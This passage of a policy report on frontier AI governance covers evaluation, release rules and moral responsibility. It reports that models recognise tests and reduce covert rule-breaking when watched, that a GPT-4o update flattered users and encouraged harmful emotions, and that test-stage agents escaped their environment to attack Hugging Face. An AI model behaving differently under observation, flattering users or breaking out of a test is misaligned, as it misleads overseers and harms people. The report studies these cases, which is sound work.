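Outsiders without special access can at least check what companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers on 100 indicators, with one point for each kind of information they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, how people use their models, and what effects that use has. People who assess slow social harms most need the information on use and effects.

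The scores before and after the fall are not directly comparable, because the index changed some indicators and added companies. A high score shows only that a company is open, since a developer can earn points by fully describing poor safeguards.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the public records of 16 companies against the commitments they had made. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model parameters from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that outsiders have no evidence the company kept its promise, but some of the 11 may have good security that they prefer not to describe.

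The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, has experts grade companies' safety practices and governance. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, no company scored above a C+. These scores predate the laws that took effect in 2026, which may have improved disclosure.

### Tests that models pass or recognise

A benchmark stops being useful when all the best models pass nearly all of it. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated its cyber evaluations, including Cybench, the 40 hacking puzzles used in the cyber risk models. If one model solves 39 puzzles and another solves all 40, the difference could be luck, and neither score shows how difficult a task the model could solve. An outside assessor who repeats the test will confirm the developer's score but learn little about the risk.

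The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a response to OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, objects that third-party audits rely on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. Legislators could require audits anyway to create demand for better methods, but those methods would take time to develop, and the early audits would provide weak evidence.

A model may also behave better in a test than in ordinary use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would identify the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

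There is evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the model o3 to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

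Assessors can make tests more realistic, examine a model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test, or compare its test behaviour with records of real use. The last two usually require the developer's help.

### How an average hides the worst case

Even on a well-designed test, a good average can conceal requests on which a model fails badly. To make such failures visible, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, built the Systemic Risk Index. It draws 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and groups them under the four risks that the Code of Practice requires developers to assess. Eighteen models receive scores from 0 to 100, and a higher score means safer behaviour. The score comes about as follows:

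1. The model responds to the original item. This result does not count, because the model may have seen the public benchmark in training.
2. The researchers alter the item in four ways that should keep its harmful purpose. They reword it, switch between formal and casual language, change the framing (for example, by asking for a list of steps), and ask the model to reconsider its answer.
3. They place the request in an invented working situation, with documents, earlier messages and pressure to complete the task.
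4. A fixed rule grades each response where the benchmark has one. Otherwise, two language models do the grading.
5. The average score gives the altered items and the working situations equal weight. The worst-case score keeps only the lowest result for each item and averages those.

Suppose one model scores 80 on all five versions of an item, and another scores 100 on each of the four alterations but 60 in the working situation. The second model has a higher average (92 versus 80) but a lower worst-case score (60 versus 80).

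The scores of all 18 models fell under the worst-case rule, by between 14 and 37 points. Five of them show the range:

| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 83.5 | 65.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 | 28.6 |

Gemma and Llama look equally safe on average, but Llama is much easier to lead into a harmful answer by changing the request.

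Part of the fall is due to chance. If a model has an independent 90% chance of passing each version of a request, it averages 90%, but it passes all five versions only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time, and all ten versions 35% of the time. Responses to similar requests are not independent, so chance explains less of the fall than this, but worst-case scores from tests with different numbers of versions are not comparable. The low score still matters because a person who wants help with an attack can also ask several times.

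Users of the index can include a model's capability in the score. If *s* is the safety score, *c* the capability score and *w* the weight on capability, the result is

*s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*.

With *w* = 0.5, a capable and careful model with *s* = 80 and *c* = 60 scores √(80 × 40) ≈ 57. A weaker and less careful model with *s* = 60 and *c* = 20 scores √(60 × 80) ≈ 69. The less careful model now ranks higher because it can do less damage. Which ranking is more useful depends on whether the reader wants to know how a model behaves or how much harm it could cause.

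The index has several weaknesses. A human rater compared 96 altered requests with the originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of those on manipulation did. The two grading models come from Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies with the highest scores. The models' grades agreed with human graders' about as well as the human graders agreed with each other, which is somewhat reassuring, but that check covered fewer than 100 responses.

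The index also cannot show whether a developer complies with EU law, as Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge. It leaves out monoculture and loss of skills, which are not among the Code's four risks. Readers may miss these limits. Of 21 people who tried the index's website, 20 felt they understood what the score represented, but only 10 felt they understood what it did not represent.

### Who should do the checking?

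Proposals for verification differ in who examines the model, who sets the standard and whether anyone can stop a release.

| Proposal | Who checks | Who sets the standard | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's "trust but verify" | State bodies and certified private organisations | Mainly the developer | No |
| Industry standards body | Outside testers, perhaps also its own | The industry | No legal power |
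| SAFE AI Act (US bill) | Government evaluators inside companies | The government | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Licensed private verifiers and auditors | The developer, subject to a verifier's judgement | Yes |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office | The developer, subject to the office's review | Yes, in the EU |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out the "trust but verify" approach, and SB 53 put much of the "trust" part into law. California has since added to the "verify" part. A new law, SB 813, requires the state to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028, and CIO Dive reports that another creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Illinois went further by requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The Carnegie report still recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

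Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier would judge whether a developer's framework is adequate, and an auditor would certify that the developer follows it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill. Requiring both checks is meant to prevent a company from passing an audit simply by promising little. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the current bills (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026), but most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect.

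The companies could act sooner on their own. In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive proposed a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American brokers under government oversight. Anthropic's chief executive wanted a federal agency that could block releases, and OpenAI's favoured an American-led international forum, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two companies on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

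The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies' planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have no government oversight, unlike FINRA, and could start by early 2027. According to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, it would support outside testing before release, set incident-reporting rules and accredit auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it would run tests itself. Meta and many developers of open-weight models would probably be outside the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry fear that its standards could keep competitors out.

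An industry body would have expertise and could update its tests quickly, but member companies could ignore unwelcome results. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) that outside testers on their own cannot change companies' behaviour. Bogen wants companies to have a duty to fix the faults testers find.

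The EU's AI Office has legal powers but few people to use them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives official figures of more than 40 staff in the safety unit and over 140 in the whole office. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that one member of the European Parliament had called for at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone. It also puts the office's initial funding at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million that Britain's institute started with.

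### Cost, secrecy and conflicts of interest

METR's inquiry into OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 worth of computing. That is 0.08% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which most of SB 53's duties begin, so a large developer can easily afford it. The burden is heavier for a public body, since the computing alone for ten such inquiries would use about 7% of the AI Office's initial funding. Albergotti (2026) argues in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* that laws on testing go out of date almost immediately. Legislators can partly avoid this by having evaluators update the methods, as the FRONTIER Act would.

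Developers also have reason to worry that outsiders will leak trade secrets or dangerous technical details. Financial auditors handle a similar problem by examining confidential accounts and publishing only their conclusions. But governments can be too secretive. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller AI companies objected when Washington kept its rulebook for frontier models private. A tester has good reason to hide the exact questions, since a developer could train a model on them, but hiding the standard a model has to meet is harder to justify.

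Conflicts of interest are the hardest problem. OpenAI supplied the computing power and the AI model for METR's inquiry into OpenAI. Companies could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could choose the assessor. Investigators could also use a rival developer's model to read the records. These changes would not stop experts from moving between assessors and developers. Two contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

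Government evaluators depend less on the companies, but they can come under political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the US testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Companies and governments would find it harder to silence evaluators who had a legal right to publish their findings.

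## When should a release be delayed, limited or reversed?

An independent evaluator can report how risky a model is, but someone still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable. There are four main rules for making this decision, and a model that passes one may fail another. The decision also depends heavily on whether the developer could undo the release if it went badly.

### Four rules for acceptable risk

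Suppose Heron's developer wants to release a more capable successor, Heron 2. Analysts study one danger, a cyberattack that causes $10 billion in damage. They estimate a 0.3% chance per year that criminals will use Heron 2 in such an attack. Most of these criminals would otherwise use another model, so the release raises the total annual chance of such an attack only from 1% to 1.02%. Heron 2 would be worth $50 million a year to its users and developer. However, the analysts cannot rule out that Heron 2 would let criminals do something no existing model can, in which case the release could raise the annual chance of an attack by as much as 5 percentage points.

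| Rule | Test | Result for Heron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | The chance of such an attack with this model is below 0.1% a year | Fails, at 0.3% |
| Added risk | The release raises the total chance by less than 0.05 percentage points | Passes, at 0.02 points |
| Costs against benefits | Expected benefits exceed expected harm | Passes, at $50 million against $2 million |
| Precaution | The developer can rule out a much greater danger | Fails, because 5 points is possible |

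A fixed limit is a level of risk that no benefit can justify exceeding. Jackson and colleagues compare such limits to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable in principle. A company cannot justify exceeding a fixed limit by pointing to its rivals. But someone has to choose the level, and analysts have to estimate the risk well enough to compare it with the limit.

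The added-risk rule makes sense for a developer that cannot control what others release. But it depends on a guess about what criminals would do without the new model, and the developer has an interest in guessing that they would do just as much harm.

Of the four rules, only weighing costs against benefits directly counts what people lose by waiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay arguing for slower progress, Anthropic's chief executive recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The rule's weakness is that it adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. The hospital that loses its records may never have used Heron 2, and whether anyone may impose that risk on it is a separate moral question.

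Under the precautionary rule, the developer has to show that the model is safe, and uncertainty counts against release. If Heron 2 did add 5 percentage points, the expected harm would be $500 million a year, ten times the benefit. Applied strictly, the rule would block almost any new model, since analysts can nearly always imagine a disaster. A milder version allows a release that the developer can limit and reverse.

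The rules can also lead to different decisions about safeguards. Suppose a filter that costs $5 million a year would cut the chance of an attack with Heron 2 from 0.3% to 0.08%, which is below the fixed limit. If the developer counts only added risk, the filter isn't worth its cost, because it can prevent at most $2 million of expected harm. If the developer counts all the harm that criminals do with its model, the filter prevents $22 million of expected harm.

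### How small increases add up

Total risk can keep rising even if every developer follows the added-risk rule, as with the unprotected models that each enabled one more criminal group. Suppose developers all agree to release a model only if it is at most 10% riskier than the riskiest model already available. Each release can then raise the baseline for the next, so the newest model's risk can reach 1.1⁷ ≈ 1.9 times the original level after seven releases and 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 times after twenty.

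A fixed baseline would prevent this. If regulators capped risk at twice its level on a certain date, the first seven releases would pass and the eighth, at 2.1 times, would not. The eighth developer might correctly object that its model was only slightly riskier than the seventh, but the developers of the ninth and tenth could say the same about the model before theirs.

### What a safety case adds

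Test results alone do not show that a model meets any of these rules. A safety case sets out the reasoning that connects the results to a claim about safety. For Heron 2, the claim might be that the annual chance of a $10 billion attack stays below 0.1% if the developer runs the model on its own servers with the filter. The argument could rest on four supporting claims:

- The tests revealed what the model can really do.
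- The filter stops nearly all requests that would help with an attack.
- Staff notice suspicious accounts and close them in time.
- Nobody can steal the model.

Outside reviewers can then challenge each claim and its evidence, and see how the claims depend on one another. A thief could run Heron 2 without the filter or the staff, so if the fourth claim is false, the safeguards in the second and third offer no protection. If a reviewer is 90% confident in each claim and the doubts are unrelated, the reviewer should be only about 66% confident (0.9⁴) that all four are true.

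A safety case also ties approval to a particular use. If the developer later offers Heron 2 without the filter, it has to make a new argument. But a safety case cannot determine how much risk is acceptable, and it is only as good as the estimates in it. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, yet Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is. A developer could therefore write a persuasive safety case based on weak risk modelling.

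### Limiting a release

A developer has several options between a full release and none. One is a staged release, in which it makes the system available to successively larger groups while watching for harm. Larger groups reveal rarer faults. If a fault occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a trial of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of producing it at least once, while a trial of 500,000 has more than a 99% chance. But larger groups do not help detect slow harms. A two-week trial of the school tutor would not show whether pupils forget how to write an essay, however many took part.

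Restricted access limits a model, or its more dangerous abilities, to certain users, such as security firms whose identity the developer has checked. This makes misuse harder, but it can exclude people with good reasons to use the model.

Developers can catch misuse that earlier tests missed by monitoring use, usually with automatic classifiers that flag suspicious conversations. But misuse is rare, so most flags can be false. Suppose 100 of 10 million daily conversations are preparations for an attack, and a classifier catches 95% of these but also flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. Staff would receive 95 real warnings and about 10,000 false ones each day, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged conversations would be dangerous. Blocking every flagged conversation would turn away thousands of legitimate users a day.

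Incident reporting lets regulators and other developers learn from a failure if the people who notice it know whom to tell. Withdrawing a release is the last resort. It limits further harm but cannot undo harm already done, and it is easiest when the developer has kept the previous version and can return to it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

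Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. No test required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company trusted the test results and the user trial over the expert testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

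The rest took less than a week:

1. On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began releasing the update, and it finished the next day.
2. Over the weekend, staff monitored how people used it. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong.
3. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives, to reduce the worst effects quickly.
4. On Monday 28 April, it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

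OpenAI found that the model also encouraged anger, impulsive actions and negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT celebrated hunger when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations.

The trial with users was a form of staged release, and it failed because it measured the wrong thing. People tend to like flattery, so a larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the worse model. In its first explanation, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

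OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an extra "alpha" stage, in some cases, for volunteers to give feedback. It also promised to announce even minor updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. These changes address the failure of that update, but OpenAI still decides how much weight to give testers' concerns.

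### Why an open-weight release is final

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o because ChatGPT's users reach the model through the company's own service. But after an open-weight release, anyone who has downloaded the model keeps a working copy. The developer can stop offering the download, but it cannot recall the copies, monitor how people use them or make anyone install a corrected version. Users can also train the model further to remove its safeguards.

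Suppose a faulty model causes $1 million of damage a day. If the developer notices after ten days and needs one more day to withdraw it, the damage is $11 million. If the model was released with open weights, the developer can't withdraw the copies, and two years of use would bring the damage to $730 million. Under the added-risk rule, an open-weight release also permanently raises the baseline for every later release.

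But open models can also help people defend themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that when AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company first tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work. Its staff then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Developers could instead give trusted defenders special access in advance, but they would have to know who will need it, and a company under attack may have no time to apply.

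A developer can run a model on its own servers for several months before publishing the weights, while it can still withdraw the model. That would expose ordinary faults, but not what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards. Testers would have to remove the safeguards and test the model themselves before publication.

### Harm before release

OpenAI models still under test attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune. The models were looking for answers to a test of their hacking skills, and most of their 17,600 actions failed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Stan calls the attack the first documented case of an AI agent escaping its test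 environment and attacking another company's live systems.

The damage was modest, but no rule that applied only at release could have prevented it. A developer also has to decide whether a test is safe to start, what the model can reach during the test, and who can stop it. In the September essay, Amodei warned that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could have caused catastrophic damage. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on that essay, quotes Amodei's worry that such a group might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. This is a prediction, and Downes doubts that Amodei's proposals match the danger.

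The incident also shows why reporting duties should cover tests. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, after reporting it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI publicly identified its models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By 24 July, neither company had published the exact dates of the attack (Fortune, 2026). Another developer with the same fault could have had a similar incident in the meantime.

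### Anthropic's delays

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed a model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic may extend it if progress is too slow.

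Anthropic has also limited models that it had already trained. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company paused general releases of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not good enough, and that it restricted its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that it is also moving more than 100 employees from teams that build models to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved.

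Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and with it much of the progress towards later models. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

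The two figures measure different things: a company can lose six weeks in a commercial race while the field as a whole loses a few days. The estimate also does not measure what Anthropic gains if it uses the time to protect the model from theft, and outsiders cannot easily check whether it does. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that the delay might just fall at a convenient point in the company's training cycle. Another replied that, after such a public promise, an employee would probably expose any deception.

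Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress, the full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay full automation by about two months. These forecasts have wide ranges, but they suggest that limiting how developers use new models can delay automation more than a single pause in training.

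Amodei and Lifland disagree about what government should do next. Amodei wants it to be able to block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk. He prefers to make each advance in capability depend on better safeguards, because this gives developers a reason to improve them. Lifland agrees that government should have the power to block, but expects endless disputes about which risks are acceptable, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, a limit that regulators could apply without settling those disputes.

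Amodei and Lifland also differ on how much delay is necessary. Amodei thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then lead in AI. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement between the two countries. If he is right, delays by single companies are useful mainly as practice.

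### The case for resilience

Delays and restrictions work only on developers that accept them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they conclude that society cannot rely mainly on well-behaved models or on keeping dangerous ones out of the wrong hands. They argue that it also needs resilience, which they call the most neglected defence and want to make central.

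The Heron 2 example shows the appeal of the argument. Expected harm from all models together is $102 million a year, given a 1.02% annual chance of a $10 billion attack. Withholding Heron 2 would reduce this by $2 million. If tested backups and recovery plans cut the damage from an attack to $4 billion, expected harm would fall by about $61 million, whichever model the criminals used.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. They also think institutions need reform as well as protection. In medicine, they say slow clinical trials may limit the benefits of faster drug discovery, and they want researchers to ask how trials could become more efficient.

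Release decisions still matter when resilience measures are in place. If Heron 2 did add 5 percentage points to the chance of an attack, the expected harm would still be $200 million a year with the backups in place, four times the model's benefit. Backups also take time to install and test. A hospital that needs two years to replace its computer systems gains little from a resilience plan if the dangerous model is released in six months, so it has a reason to want a delay.

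## Who is morally responsible when many people contribute to a harm?

If a released model harms people, its developers, deployers and users may all have contributed, and ordinary ideas about blame fit such cases badly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* explains that people have mostly thought about moral responsibility among friends, neighbours and co-workers, where one person harms another.

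### Past harm and future harm

Someone responsible for a past harm owes an explanation for it and perhaps deserves blame, while someone responsible for preventing future harm has a task. A lifeguard who has just come on duty is responsible for the swimmers, although nobody has drowned and the lifeguard has done nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes several writers on computing who want to focus less on blame and punishment and more on such duties, which come from people's roles and relationships.

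Blame for a fault and the duty to fix it can fall on different people. An engineer may deserve no blame for a fault that nobody could have known about, but still have a duty to fix it because no one else can. Legal liability is a separate question, because courts sometimes order people to pay compensation for harm that was not their fault.

Suppose a software firm builds a loan-screening tool on Heron, and 400 banks buy it. Each year, 50,000 seasonal workers, such as fruit pickers and ski instructors, apply for loans that they could repay. The tool wrongly rejects 20,000 of them, or 50 at each bank. Several parties contributed:

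- Heron's developer knew that the model handled irregular income badly, but mentioned this only deep in a technical document.
- The software firm tested the tool mainly on people with steady salaries, because it had the most data on them.
- The banks relied on the tool's overall accuracy. They could not easily notice the errors, because a bank never learns whether someone it rejected would have repaid.
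- Loan officers could overrule the tool, but their managers questioned those who did so often.

Earlier loan officers may have contributed too, if the tool learned from their biased decisions. The Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association, 2023) points out that such systems also cannot use information they were not built to receive. An applicant with a signed contract for next winter might persuade a loan officer, but the tool's score would stay the same.

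### The problem of many hands

When many officials contribute to a government decision, it is difficult to hold any of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980). Thompson rejects two common answers. One is to blame whoever is at the top, but then a software firm's chief executive would be guilty of a testing failure that nobody had reported. The other is to blame the whole organisation, but then the receptionist would be as guilty as the head of testing, or no individual would be guilty at all.

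Thompson prefers to judge each person by two criteria. The causal criterion is that the person's act or omission contributed to the result, even if it was not the only cause. The volitional criterion is that the person was not forced to act and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. A manager at the software firm who approved the tool without having it tested on seasonal workers meets both criteria. A loan officer who followed the tool's score contributed to the harm, but had little reason to think the score was wrong and faced pressure to accept it.

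Thompson returned to the problem in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), arguing that individual responsibility in organisations is not as hard to assign as it seems if people apply the criteria carefully. Describing the outcome precisely helps, because one manager may well have decided to skip a particular test even if no one person caused "unfair lending".

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in the 1990s and described three further barriers to accountability. People treat bugs as inevitable, so nobody has to answer for them. They blame the computer, as when a bank tells an applicant that "the system" refused the loan. And companies claim ownership of software while denying liability for what it does. One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its software was faulty, but the manufacturer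 had also left out mechanical safety locks used in earlier models.

Even if everyone in the lending case gets the blame they deserve, the total may seem too small for the harm. Each bank was somewhat careless towards 50 people, and the software firm left out one test. The small total may still be fair, because small faults can add up to a serious harm. But blame alone then gives each party little reason to change.

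### The responsibility gap

Many hands can be a problem with any technology. In *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create another problem, which can arise even when nobody is at fault. The argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for a result only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between different actions.
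2. With an ordinary product, the instructions pass control from the manufacturer to the operator. If someone burns down a house while using a candle properly, that person is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects a candle to do that.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour with experience, so the manufacturer cannot predict what it will do, and the operator often cannot supervise it.
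4. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible. Society must give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns how people move around an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but could not have predicted this delay. Such a system learns by trial and error, so some errors are a necessary part of its learning rather than a defect.

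The loan-screening tool is more predictable than the lift if the software firm changes it only through occasional updates. Nobody can foresee every decision it will make, but the firm did not need to foresee any particular rejection. It could have run the tool on the records of 1,000 seasonal workers who had repaid earlier loans and found that it would have rejected about 400.

Matthias anticipates this objection and replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors. Even if we know that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, we still don't know who is responsible when one does not. This is a good reply when the error is a rare accident, but it is weaker when the errors follow a pattern that the firm could easily have discovered, because the firm then chose to expose a group of people to a risk it could have known about. Matthias also accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for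 selling a learning machine without proper warnings.

### Four gaps or none

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are at least four responsibility gaps, and that they can have organisational and legal causes as well as technical ones. Some can therefore arise even with machines that do not learn. The gaps differ considerably, as the lending case shows.

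| Gap | What is missing | In the lending case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | A small gap, because the software firm left out an obvious test |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part in what happened | Loan officers cannot explain the scores they relied on |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | A gap if a state-owned bank uses the tool |
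| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and willing to carry them out | The largest gap, because nobody had the job of comparing rejections across the 400 banks |

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. For Tigard, holding someone responsible can mean several things, such as judging their character, asking for their reasons or demanding that they change. When one of these does not fit, another usually does. Tigard even thinks people can hold a machine to account in a limited sense, by correcting or restricting it.

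The lending case partly supports Tigard. Managers at the software firm can explain why they left out the test, and they can correct the tool, whether or not they deserve much blame. But correcting a tool is not the same as holding it responsible, because a rejected fruit picker may want an explanation and an apology, which only people can give. The table's last row is also a difficulty for Tigard. Someone could have compared the banks' rejections, but a duty to do so does not protect anyone if nobody knows they have it.

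### Young's social connection model

Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher, proposed a way to assign such duties without first finding someone to blame. Young's main example was clothing made in sweatshops. Shoppers and retailers may break no law, but their ordinary decisions help to keep wages low and factories dangerous. Under Young's social connection model, everyone who contributes to an unjust process in this way shares a duty to change it, mostly by acting together. How much each should do depends on four considerations:

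- Power is influence over the process. The software firm can correct the tool for 400 banks at once, while a single bank can change only its own practice.
- Privilege is the benefit someone gets from the process. Banks save money on screening and can afford to spend some of it on checks.
- Interest is what someone stands to gain from change. Seasonal workers have the most to gain, so Young would give them a share of the task too, such as reporting rejections through a union.
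- Collective ability is the means to act together. The banks' trade association could collect anonymous records of rejections and look for patterns.

The model assigns responsibility where blame cannot, but it does not rank the four considerations. Seasonal workers have the strongest interest but the least power, and many people would find it unfair to give them more work because the tool harmed them.

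The philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised another objection. Young mostly avoids blaming people for their part in structural injustice, but a duty that someone ignores for long enough becomes a past failure. Suppose the trade association asks banks for their records in January and one bank refuses. By the following January, that bank has both taken part in an unfair process and declined to help end it, and others can reasonably blame it for declining.

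*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a set of voluntary guidelines, uses a narrower principle that resembles Young's idea of power. Each party should handle a risk if it has enough information and ability to act constructively, or if it has substantially more of both than others in the chain. Heron's developer would test how the model handles irregular income, and the software firm would test loan decisions. The banks would have to use the information they received and ask for more if they needed it.

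### What developers owe

The conditions of knowledge and control also help show what a developer owes to people its model may affect. Ignorance excuses only those who could not reasonably have found out, so the developer has to try to foresee harms and test for them. How much effort is reasonable depends on the stakes. A test on 1,000 old loans takes little effort compared with the harm of 20,000 wrongful rejections a year, but no developer can test every use of a general-purpose model.

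The developer also has to disclose what it learns. In Matthias's account, instructions transfer responsibility because they let the operator predict what the product will do. If Heron's developer hides a known weakness on page 180 of a document, the software firm does not really gain that ability, and the developer keeps some of the responsibility. If the warning is prominent and the firm ignores it, most of the responsibility moves to the firm.

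Finally, a developer that can still change a model after release has a duty to fix any fault found in it. The duty includes telling customers about the fault, since 400 banks may want to reconsider applicants they have already rejected. A developer that publishes a model's weights has a stronger duty to test the model beforehand, because it chose to give up control and cannot reasonably use that as an excuse.

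### Imposing risk on people who do not benefit

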